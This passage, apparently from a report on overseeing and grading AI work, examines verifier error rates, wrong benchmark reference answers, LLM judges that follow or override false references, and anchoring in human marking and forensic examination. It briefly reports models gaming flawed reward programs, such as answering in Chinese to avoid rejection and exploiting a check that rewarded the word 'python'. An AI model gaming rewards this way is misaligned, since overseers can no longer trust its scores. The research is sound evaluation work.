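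The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so the matcher may have rejected a different share of all correct answers. Suppose a model gives 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, and the matcher rejects all the wrong ones. If 38.5% of the matcher's rejections are mistakes, it has rejected about 125 correct answers, or about 16% of the 800.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) shows how much depends on the choice of matcher. Xin rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is certainly a mistake and no one has to judge it. The table shows how four matchers did on the kinds of rewriting each was meant to handle.

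| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text matcher from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation; fractions against decimals |
| Three-stage matcher (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | The program crashed or could not read the answer |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74% of failures) |

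The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different results on about half of the answers. Reported scores can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely mention. A full stop or a line break at the end of an answer was often enough to cause a failure, and most failures had nothing to do with difficult mathematics.

Xin also found that the three-stage matcher accepts some wrong answers. It allows an error of one part in 10,000, so it passed every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. These figures don't measure how often matchers fail in real training, because models don't produce the rewritten forms equally often.

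### What these errors do to learning

Gupta and Joshi write the two error rates in terms of *r\**, which is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *r*, the reward the program gives.

ρ⁺ = P(r = 1 | r\* = 0), the false-accept rate

ρ⁻ = P(r = 0 | r\* = 1), the false-reject rate

A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

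Balanced accuracy is (1 + *J*)/2, so a perfect program has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. If the errors are random, *J* measures how strongly training favours right answers over wrong ones. A lower *J* slows learning, zero stops it, and a negative *J* trains the model towards wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based matchers almost never accept wrong maths answers and reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average, so *J* is around 0.9. On general science questions, the matchers reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Software tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. Tests written by language models are an exception. In one study the survey covers, 62% of them were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

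The effect of a false reject is easiest to see in a single training step. In a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a score based on how its reward compares with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right. If the matcher accepts both, each scores +1.73. If it rejects one because of its form, the accepted answer scores +2.65 and the rejected one −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. If only one answer is right and the matcher rejects it, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

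This happened often when Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Early in training, the matcher found no right answer for about 50% of the questions, but the true figure was about 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the model had found a right answer at least once, but the training step didn't use it. These tend to be hard questions, where a rare success is most useful.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the matcher rejects. Training with it raised the average score on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from one test, which the researchers had built from questions whose answers are hard to match. Its score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the other three scores changed by about a point each, and one of them fell. The matcher was also known to make mistakes on the training questions, so the benefit on an ordinary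 set would probably be smaller. The researchers did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

In practice, a program's errors are seldom random, and a model can learn to avoid or exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese only because the program rejected English. False accepts can do much more damage. When a program in another experiment rewarded any response that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct program. But weak tests do not always lower accuracy. In one coding experiment, they raised training rewards by 8 points without changing the model's accuracy on new problems, because the model never learned to exploit them.

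### What changes when the overseer can use judgement

The false rejects of these programs show how often correct work departs from a reference, but not how a person or an AI judge would treat the same work. Hardly any reader would fail an answer over a full stop, and few would fail a patch because a helper function has a different name. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit could see the accepted fix and still recognised that other fixes would be valid. But they were looking for unfair tests, and an overseer who is only grading patches may be less alert to that possibility.

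Judgement helps less when the reference misstates the task. An overseer who has the sympy fix may expect a patch to solve all three problems, as the tests require. To avoid this, the overseer has to go back to the source material, here the issue, and check what it requires.

Overseers who use judgement without the reference make a different mix of mistakes. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but had neither the accepted fix nor the stronger tests. Depending on the model and how much effort it spent, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the 55 wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the 35 correct ones. Some of the false accepts may have been sound, because the issue may not justify the tests that 32 of the patches failed.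 The reviewers did best on the six patches where the issue clearly required the tested behaviour, but six is too few for a reliable rate.

The reviewers also had a partial reference, because a model can remember a published fix that it isn't shown. Given only the issue, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, reproduced 67% of the lines that the accepted fixes had changed, not counting lines already in the issue. An AI also labeled the reviews in which the model's memory of a fix seemed decisive. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the rest, though harder patches could explain the difference.

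## What happens when the reference answer is wrong

The triangle in the MT-Bench question mentioned earlier has corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4's reference answer begins with the standard formula for the area:

area = ½ × |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The first corner contributes 0, the second −1 × (3 − 0) = −3, and the third 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. The total is −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 dropped the minus sign on the second term, got 3 − 3 = 0, and concluded that the three points lie on one line.

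An overseer could catch this mistake without redoing the calculation, because every point on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 3) has equal coordinates and (−1, 1) does not. But an overseer who only compares answers with the reference has no reason to check this.

This was one of 15 faulty references among the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined. Some of the 15 had the right final answer but invalid reasoning, which would mislead only an overseer who follows it.

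### How often references are wrong

A language model wrote the MT-Bench references, but questions and keys from experts can have faults too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, many of whom adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions left a convention unspecified, so the key had to allow more than one answer.

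Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Let *k* be the share of references that are wrong and *m* the share of responses that are right. Suppose the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong response never happens to match a wrong reference. Then a response matches only when both are right, and

share of mismatches in which the response is right = km / (1 − (1 − k)m)

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right half the time is correct in about 5% of the cases where its answer differs from the reference. That share rises to 31% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 71% for one that is right 98% of the time. Reference answers that were good enough for grading a weak model can therefore cause most of a strong model's apparent errors.

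Physics benchmarks seem to have reached that point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them.

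| Benchmark | Questions | Reviewed | Faulty question or reference | Genuine model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | 5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 3 |

Most of the remaining cases on PRISM-Physics and PHYBench were correct answers that the grading software failed to recognise. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of questions written by experts. At least 43% of the 202 questions in HLE-Physics were faulty. Removing those questions and correcting the grading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%.

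In the table, "faulty" includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so the table does not give a rate of wrong references. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without giving the formula, and two common conventions lead to energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewers could not see CritPt's official answers, so the 21 faults they found there must be in the questions.

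They derived their own answers for CritPt instead. On the 56 original questions, before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against these answers. Its published score on all 70 questions is 32%. The 14 missing questions cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol would still score 66% if it failed all of them. The official answers may be wrong, the official grader may reject equivalent forms, or the model may have had better tools when it scored 83%. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the official answers.

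In a 2025 audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong. This estimate covers wrong answers alone.

Reviewers who check only the questions a model failed can find right answers that were marked wrong because of a bad reference. They miss wrong answers that were marked right, since those questions count as successes. They may also trust the model too much. On one HLE question, all four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Four matching answers that disagree with the key are a good reason to check it, but they do not prove it wrong.

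### A slightly wrong reference and an unrelated one

Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of wrong references. In one condition, people edited correct references to make the reasoning or facts wrong and change the final answer, while keeping the style the same. In the other, each judge received a reference for a different question. In both conditions, the prompt included the statement that the reference "is always correct".

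On the questions GPT-4o could answer, its agreement with the human verdicts (κ) was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.50 with an unrelated one, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with an edited one. The difference between an unrelated reference and none is within the margin of error. On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, an unrelated reference may have lowered agreement, since κ was 0.09 with one and 0.22 without a reference, but those figures are uncertain too.

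When the reference answers were edited to be wrong, the judges rejected a very large share of correct responses, while false accepts stayed low. A correct response stops matching the reference once the reference is changed, but an incorrect response usually matches neither version, so its verdict stays the same.

An unrelated reference probably did less harm than an edited one because a judge can see that it answers a different question, while the flaw in an edited reference is harder to see. This is a problem for developers because errors in real answer keys resemble those in the edited references. For example, a solution with a missing minus sign is still on topic, well laid out and nearly right.

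Knowing the correct answer did not noticeably help the judges when the reference was wrong. With edited references, κ was 0.22 on questions the judge had answered correctly and 0.24 on questions it had not.

But the judges did not always defer to the edited references. A judge that did would reject nearly every response, which would bring κ close to 0. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. GPT-4o wrote that the reference "contains significant inaccuracies" and marked the response correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

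### When judges write their own references

A judge that uses its own answer as the reference has a wrong reference whenever it gets the question wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues studied this in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) with 11 models and 21 tasks, including multiple-choice exams, school maths and chatbot dialogues. Each model answered the questions and also judged whether three weaker models had answered them correctly.

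Without references, the judges seemed to do far worse on questions they could not answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, their F1 scores for spotting right responses were between 86 and 91 on questions they had answered correctly and between 33 and 55 on the rest. F1 falls when a judge misses right responses or accepts wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues argue that this gap exaggerates the link between answering and judging. Most judges tended to say "correct". Averaged over the tasks, the share of responses they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. They therefore did well on right responses and badly on wrong ones, whether or not they knew the answer. Questions that a strong judge gets wrong are usually ones that weaker models get wrong too, so the judge sees more wrong responses on those questions. Once the researchers controlled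 for whether the response was right, the link between answering and judging was generally weak.

That complicates the case for references, which rests partly on judges failing on problems they cannot solve. Some of those failures may occur because judges are lenient in general and the answers they are grading are wrong. Leniency would not explain Krumdick and colleagues' results for choosing between two responses, because each pair contained exactly one right response.

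Giving the judges their own answers as references raised the correlation between answering and judging by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues recommend the method because it lets a developer choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But the correlation can rise because verdicts improve on questions the judge knows, because they get worse on questions it doesn't know, or both. The business and finance results suggest both, since the judges' own answers helped on questions they had got right and helped little or did harm on the others. The method makes a judge's mistakes easier to predict but doesn't remove them.

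### Judges that disregard a false reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026, revised in June) found that thirteen judges often did not follow a false reference answer. The researchers took about 3,450 short factual questions from four collections and replaced each correct answer with a false one. A "random" swap used another answer of the same type from the same collection. A "plausible" swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, and the researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges recognised as wrong.

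Each judge then graded two responses to each question, one giving the true answer and one giving the false answer. It graded them first with the true reference, then with the false one. The researchers scored a verdict as correct if it followed the reference, so with a false reference, a judge had to reject the true answer and accept the false one.

GPT-4o's score on SciQ, a set of school science questions, fell by 48.7 points with random swaps and by 22.0 points with plausible ones. Other judges' scores fell by as much as 60 points, but GPT-5's fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections.

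A single score doesn't show the large differences in how the judges behaved. The next table lists the two responses separately for five of the judges, using SciQ with random swaps.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer | Score for following the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
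| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |

GPT-5 followed the false reference, passing the response that matched it and rejecting the true answer. Qwen 2.5 72B often passed the true answer despite the reference. The small Qwen3 model passed most responses of either kind. GPT-4o rejected most responses of either kind, as though a response had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge.

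In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference is Bing Russell, an actor, and the response gives the same answer. GPT-4o noted that the response repeated an incorrect reference and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it failed the response.

The researchers conclude that judges rely too heavily on what they learned in training. Their best evidence comes from questions that a judge itself answered wrongly. When they used that wrong answer as the false reference, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when they believed it. The comparison isn't perfect, because judges may hold weaker beliefs about questions they get wrong. But other results also support the conclusion. Judges resisted the false reference more when it was a famous person, and less when the question concerned facts that change quickly.

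Instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its drop on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points but slightly reduced the drop with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which the judge followed the reference without reasoning but not with it. In all 50, the judge had explicitly overridden the reference. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones at following the reference.

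### Why one study finds deference and the other defiance

For GPT-4o, one of three judges that appear in both studies, the results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, when the response was right and the reference was wrong, GPT-4o usually followed the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, it rejected the true answer at least 85% of the time in all four collections, with either kind of swap. It went against the reference mainly when the response repeated the reference's false answer. Krumdick and colleagues had few such cases, because their responses came from models that had never seen the edited references and would match one only by making the same error.

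The two studies also used different scoring. Krumdick and colleagues compared verdicts with the truth, so rejecting a right answer counted as a mistake, while the other study counted the same rejection as correct.

These two differences follow from the designs and the published figures, but other explanations are more speculative. Prompt wording probably accounts for some of the difference in results. Krumdick and colleagues told judges that the reference was always correct. The standard prompt in the other study did not, and a firmer instruction in that study made GPT-4o follow the reference more closely. However, nobody has run both prompts on the same questions.

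The kind of error may matter too. Overseers resisted plausible mistakes less than random ones, and the edited business references were closer to plausible mistakes. Those references also included several lines of working, which might make them more persuasive than a single false name, but neither study varied the amount of working.

The κ values of 0.22 and 0.24 show that judges did no better with edited references on questions they could answer. This is evidence against the explanation that judges defer to the reference on finance because they know less about it than about school science.

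Nobody has explained why GPT-5 follows references so closely. Training in step-by-step reasoning could be one cause. With random swaps on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points and the ordinary version lost 49, but the gap was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning version lost 40 points and ordinary version 44. In the school physics study described earlier, recent judges also deferred to false solutions, so GPT-5 may not be unusual among newer models.

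### Whether a judge should overrule the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* treats it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference answer, and there are good reasons to do so. Facts change after a model's training ends, and a judge that relies on its training data will mark a response wrong for correctly naming a new champion or president. Some tests deliberately use invented facts to check whether a model can follow a document that contradicts its training data. If judges substitute their own answers without telling anyone, the score also depends on which judge the developer chose.

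An overseer who must decide whether work is right has to read these scores differently. In this experiment, every verdict that follows a false reference is factually wrong. Leaving aside any verdicts of "not attempted", which the prompt also allowed, a judge's accuracy against the truth is 100% minus its score for following the reference, so the judge that follows the reference most often is the least accurate. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-5's score of 95.3% becomes an accuracy of 4.7%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's 35.1% becomes 64.9%.

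GPT-5 had also recognised the plausible false answers as wrong when the researchers asked about them separately. It still accepted 99.8% of the SciQ responses that repeated them. The prompt required a single-letter verdict, so the judge could not object.

Whether overruling helps depends on which is more reliable, the judge or the reference. Suppose a judge answers a share *j* of questions correctly and a share *k* of the references are wrong, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the judge alone is right with probability *kj*, and the reference alone is right with probability (1 − k)(1 − j). The first is larger when

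j > 1 − k

A judge should overrule the reference only if the judge is right more often than the reference is. On the 40 MT-Bench questions from Krumdick and colleagues, the five judges' own answers were right between 65% and 85% of the time, while only 62.5% of GPT-4's original references were sound, so a judge could reasonably have overruled many of those references. On the business questions, a judge should usually defer, because financial analysts wrote every reference and reviewed it for accuracy, while the best model, GPT-4o, was right 68% of the time.

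The rule is rough because errors are often shared. A model trained on data similar to GPT-4's might drop the same minus sign. An average also doesn't show differences between questions, since a judge can be almost certain about Shere Khan and unsure about a lease payment.

An overseer can report separately whether the response matches the reference and whether the reference itself seems right. The first report would keep scores comparable between judges, and the second would show a person which references to check. The separate notes that Krumdick and colleagues requested from their human graders served a similar purpose, but neither study's AI judges were asked for anything like them.

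How well this works depends on how many wrong references the judge can recognise. A developer could measure that by planting known errors in a key and counting how many the judge reports and how often it objects to correct references. There was almost no drop when the false reference matched the judge's own belief, which suggests that the judge would not report errors it shares. Finding those errors takes a checker who makes different mistakes, such as an expert who solves the problem before seeing the key.

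## Whether model answers anchor human graders, and whether order matters

Exam markers usually study the marking scheme before they read any scripts, so few form a view of a question before seeing the official answer. This helps an exam board get similar marks from different markers, but it is harder to establish whether those marks are right, because the official answer normally defines what counts as right.

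### What marking schemes do to agreement

Markers can disagree widely about the same script, even in mathematics. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes studies from 1912 and 1913 in which Starch and Elliott expected teachers' marks to vary less in mathematics than in English, but found that they varied more. Starch and Elliott suspected that some teachers had penalised untidiness while others had ignored it.

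Marking schemes should reduce such differences by fixing what earns marks. But *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review by AlphaPlus Consultancy for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, found relatively little detailed research on the effect of these schemes, and even less that supported clear conclusions.

In one of the larger studies in the review, Bramley compared examiners' marks with their team leaders' marks in 38 public exams. Among questions worth the same number of marks, examiners and team leaders agreed more often on those with a single correct answer than on those with a list of creditable points. On single-answer questions, they agreed less often when the mark scheme included variants, restrictions or examples of wrong answers.

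That last result is awkward for anyone who hopes to protect valid alternative answers by listing them. The lists may not cause the disagreement, since examiners mostly write them for questions that students answer in many ways. But an exam board that chose its questions and mark schemes only for high agreement between markers would end up with short keys and little room for unexpected answers.

The team leaders in Bramley's study could see the examiner's mark when they gave their own, which may have raised agreement. Black, Suto and Bramley later used marks given independently and mostly confirmed the earlier findings. They also found that markers were less accurate on atypical answers. Suto and Nádas found lower accuracy on maths questions that allowed alternative answers. "Accurate" in such studies generally means close to the senior examiners' mark.

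### Providing for answers nobody foresaw

Pollitt and colleagues, also covered in the review, argue that a marking scheme should prepare markers for correct answers its writer did not anticipate. They sort schemes into four levels. The table illustrates these with an invented question, "Why does a wet towel dry faster on a windy day?"

| Level | What the scheme contains | Entry for the towel question |
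|---|---|---|
| 0 | No real help | One mark for a suitable answer |
| 1 | A model answer | Wind carries damp air away from the towel |
| 2 | A list of acceptable answers, sometimes with unacceptable ones | Accept "drier air replaces damp air"; reject "wind is cold" |
| 3 | The principle behind the decisions as well | Credit any answer in which wind removes water vapour from around the towel |

A pupil might write that the wind keeps the air near the towel from becoming saturated. Markers using the level 1 or level 2 scheme may disagree about whether this is close enough to the listed wording, but markers using the level 3 scheme can settle this by applying its principle.

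Pollitt and colleagues illustrate their argument with many GCSE questions, but the review notes that such theoretical work often comes with little evidence. A longer mark scheme isn't necessarily better. Markers of English tests for 14-year-olds had the aims of each question, sample content, performance criteria and example answers, but they relied mostly on the performance criteria and remained unsure about several important points. The review suggests that so much detail had obscured the principle.

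### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two markers who both fail every valid alternative answer will agree perfectly on those answers, even though both are wrong. Agreement can also rise because markers use fewer grades. The International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school diploma, tested new essay criteria with 16 markers and 40 essays. Markers gave the same grade as the senior examiners more than half the time under the new criteria, up from about a third under the old ones. However, the senior examiners gave 80% of the essays a C or a D under the new criteria, compared with 55% under the old ones. A marker who gave only Cs and Ds would therefore have agreed with them more often under the new criteria without judging the essays any better.

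Correlation has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure whether one marker is more generous overall than another. If a marker added five marks to every script, the new totals would correlate perfectly with the old ones. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the totals that an AI agent and human markers gave to handwritten university exams. The AI's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though it had three structured marking schemes. That difference matters little to most students, but it can change the grade of those near a boundary. The comparison also can't show whether the AI was too generous or the human markers were too harsh.

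Rezaei and Lovorn tested more directly how a marking scheme affects judgement by having people mark the same two essays with and without one. The first essay was well written but did not address the task, while the second addressed the task but had spelling and grammar errors. The scheme emphasised relevance, so it should have favoured the second essay.

According to Ofqual's review, the scheme lowered marks by about 10 percentage points but did not direct markers' attention to relevance. Education students preferred the well-written essay with or without the scheme. Business and marketing students preferred the relevant essay without the scheme and rated the two about equally with it. None of the students had training in this scheme, and two essays are too few to generalize from, but the result shows that markers can have the right criteria and still reward something else.

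A scheme for essays is also very different from a worked solution to a maths problem or a programming task. To test whether a solution anchors human graders, researchers would have to randomly choose which graders see it. The scripts would need to include valid alternatives and errors that the solution does not cover, all identified by experts beforehand, because agreement with the official marks would not show whether graders had rejected those alternatives or missed those errors.

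### Moderators who see the first mark

In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005) report an experiment on anchoring in which graders saw an earlier grade instead of a model answer. They studied politics exams, which universities often check by having a second person, the moderator, review the first marker's grades. They found that moderators changed the first grade by less than two independent markers' grades differed. They concluded that independent double marking is more objective and reliable, though it costs much more to administer.

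This experiment tests the effect of seeing another person's mark, not of seeing a solution. A moderator can adopt a mark with little further work, because it is already a verdict on the same script. A marker who has a solution must still read the student's answer and compare the two.

Moving less than independent markers differ is not necessarily anchoring, because the first mark is also evidence. Suppose the first marker gives an essay 60 and the moderator, working alone, would have given it 70. If both are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate from the two opinions is 65. A perfectly sensible moderator would therefore move the mark by 5, half the difference between independent markers. More generally, if *d* is the difference between the two opinions, and *v₁* and *v₂* are the variances of the first marker's and the moderator's errors,

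justified change = d × v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

A moderator who is more reliable than the first marker should move the mark by more than half the difference between their judgments. Anchoring would make the change smaller.

Moderators may also leave marks alone because their job is to keep marks that are justifiable. In an example from Durham University's *Moderation Examples*, a moderator would have given several essays different marks but changes nothing because she recognises that the first marks are justifiable. Her decision reveals little about how the first marks affected her judgement. The University of Oxford's *Moderated marking guidelines* (2025) defend moderation on the grounds that reliable assessment comes from clear criteria and calibration between markers, not just from the number of people who mark each script. This defence is reasonable if the calibration works, but checking that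 requires independent marks on at least some scripts.

### Grades suggested by an AI

An AI's suggested grade could affect an instructor much as a first marker's grade affects a moderator. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system in which the model proposes scores and feedback and the instructor makes the final decision. The study compares the model's scores with human scores. This comparison measures how good the suggestions are, but not how far a bad one would shift an instructor's grade.

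If instructors are drawn towards the AI's suggestions, its bias will pass into the final grades. Suppose an AI gives totals 0.68 marks higher than instructors would give alone, as in the handwritten exams. If the instructors moved halfway towards those totals, students would gain about a third of a mark on average. Comparing the AI's marks with the final ones would also make the AI look more accurate than it was.

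*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment that avoided this problem. During one semester in 2025, 11 teaching assistants on a university course received AI drafts of feedback for some submissions, but only after they had finished grading. The trial therefore cannot measure whether an AI's opinion changes grades, but showing the AI draft after grading is a simple way to keep the grade independent.

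*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* gives evidence from a different task that machine scores can sway people. Participants compared an unknown culprit's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar to the culprit's when told that the software had rated it a closer match, although the scores were random. Comparing faces is largely a matter of impression, whereas a marker can check a line of algebra, which should give some protection. The marker has less to check when deciding whether an incomplete proof deserves three marks or four.

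### How knowing the answer changes a sense of difficulty

Seeing a solution can distort a marker's sense of how hard a question is. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes experiments from 1987 in which Jacoby and Kelley demonstrated the effect with anagrams. People unscrambled strings such as "fscar" and rated how difficult each would be for others. Some had first read a list of words that included the solutions to half of the anagrams. They solved those anagrams faster and rated them as easier for other people, who would not have seen the list.

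The participants judged an anagram's difficulty by how easily they solved it themselves. When a word came to mind quickly, they could not tell how much of that ease came from the anagram and how much from having seen the word on the list. Telling them about this effect did not remove it. It disappeared only when they also had to say whether they recognised each solution from the list, which led them to stop relying on how easy the anagram had felt.

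In another condition, people saw "scarf" immediately before "fscar". They couldn't experience how hard the anagram was to solve, so they had to rely on rules, such as that rare words are harder. Their difficulty ratings had little relation to how long other people took to solve the anagrams, and were less accurate than the ratings from people who had read the list earlier. A marker who reads the worked solution before trying the question is in a similar position.

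Goranson found a related effect in 1976. He gave people the answers to puzzles and asked them to go through the motions of solving each one as if they didn't know the answer. They greatly underestimated how long the puzzles took people who had to solve them without the answers. The National Research Council warns that a teacher who makes this mistake could judge students to be slow.

Time pressure may make the problem worse, and markers often have many scripts and little time. *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment* (2004) proposes that people estimate what others perceive by starting from their own view and adjusting it. In its experiments, people's estimates stayed closer to their own views when they had to hurry, and moved further away when they had an incentive to be accurate.

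All these experiments concern judgements about other people's experience, not about whether an answer is correct, so the most likely effects on marking are indirect. A marker who finds a step obvious might give too little credit for discovering it, set the pass mark too high, or fail to notice that a student skipped it. Missing a skipped step would make marking more lenient, whereas the AI judges of proofs discussed earlier became less lenient when they had a solution. Knowing the answer evidently gives an overseer both useful information and a distorted sense of the task, so a good procedure would keep the information and limit the distortion. Forensic scientists have tried to do this by controlling when an examiner sees the reference.

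### Fingerprint examiners who changed what they saw

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, which is often smudged or partial, with a clear print from a known person. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each and recorded which features they identified in the crime-scene mark before and after seeing the clear print. The software first showed only the crime-scene mark, and the examiner labelled its minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. It then showed the clear print and let the examiner revise those labels.

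| True source of the prints | Examiner's conclusion | Comparisons with minutiae added or deleted | Minutiae added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Same finger | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger | Inconclusive | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger | Different fingers | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers | Inconclusive | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers | Different fingers | 28.1% | 4.6% |

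Many of these changes were probably improvements. Examiners added far more minutiae when the prints came from the same finger, even when they reached no conclusion. A matching print shows an examiner where to look in a blurred area, just as a correct solution may lead a grader to a step that needs closer reading. A panel that reviewed a small sample of the responses found most of the changes reasonable, but it found occasional cases in which an examiner had marked a feature that no one could have detected without the comparison print.

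The changes made examiners agree with each other more. Among the identifications, the share of minutiae in clear areas that every examiner had marked rose from 17% to 23%. That could mean they all noticed real features, or that seeing the same print led them all to see the same features. As in exam marking, we can't tell which from the rise in agreement.

Only one of the 578 comparisons of prints from different fingers produced a false identification. The examiner had first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other one and added 13. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none declared a match. Seeing the comparison print may not fully explain the error, because this examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, which suggests generally careless work.

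The same process contributed to a famous mistake in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Ulery and colleagues report that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven original points so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. An official inquiry concluded that the FBI's examiners had begun to find features in the Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints.

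Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, found that seeing a comparison print affected how experts analysed a mark, but also that the same experts analysed the same mark differently at different times when they had no print to compare. A study that compares experts' analyses before and after they see a reference therefore counts some of this inconsistency as an effect of the reference.

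### Recording a judgement before seeing the reference

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a fixed order for examining DNA. The analyst first works out which genetic variants a crime-scene sample contains, how many people contributed to it and whether the test may have missed anything, then writes down which variants would include or exclude a person. Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last, after calculating how common matching people are in the population.

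A 2015 letter, *Context Management Toolbox*, extended the idea under the name linear sequential unmasking. In general form, the procedure has four steps:

1. A colleague holds back the reference and any information the examiner does not need.
2. The examiner studies the evidence alone and records what it contains.
3. The examiner sees the reference and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner may then revise the first record within set limits, and documents every change.

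An expanded version also covers the order in which the examiner should see everything else they need. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the examiner should begin with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a similar system that police already use, which reveals the reference print only after the examiner has finished analysing the mark. The police are also considering hiding the matching software's score and shuffling its list of candidates, so that neither the score nor the ranking influences the examiner.

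For example, suppose a four-mark question asks for a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The reference solution uses induction, which proves the case n = 1 and then shows that each case implies the next. One student instead pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to 2*n*, and the student counts *n*/2 pairs, for a total of *n*².

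At the second step, the marker has the question and the script but no solution. The marker tries *n* = 3 and finds that 1 and 5 make a pair but 3 is left over. The proof is sound when *n* is even but ignores the middle number when *n* is odd. The gap is easy to fill because the middle number is always *n*, so the total is still *n*². The marker records the gap and gives the proof three marks.

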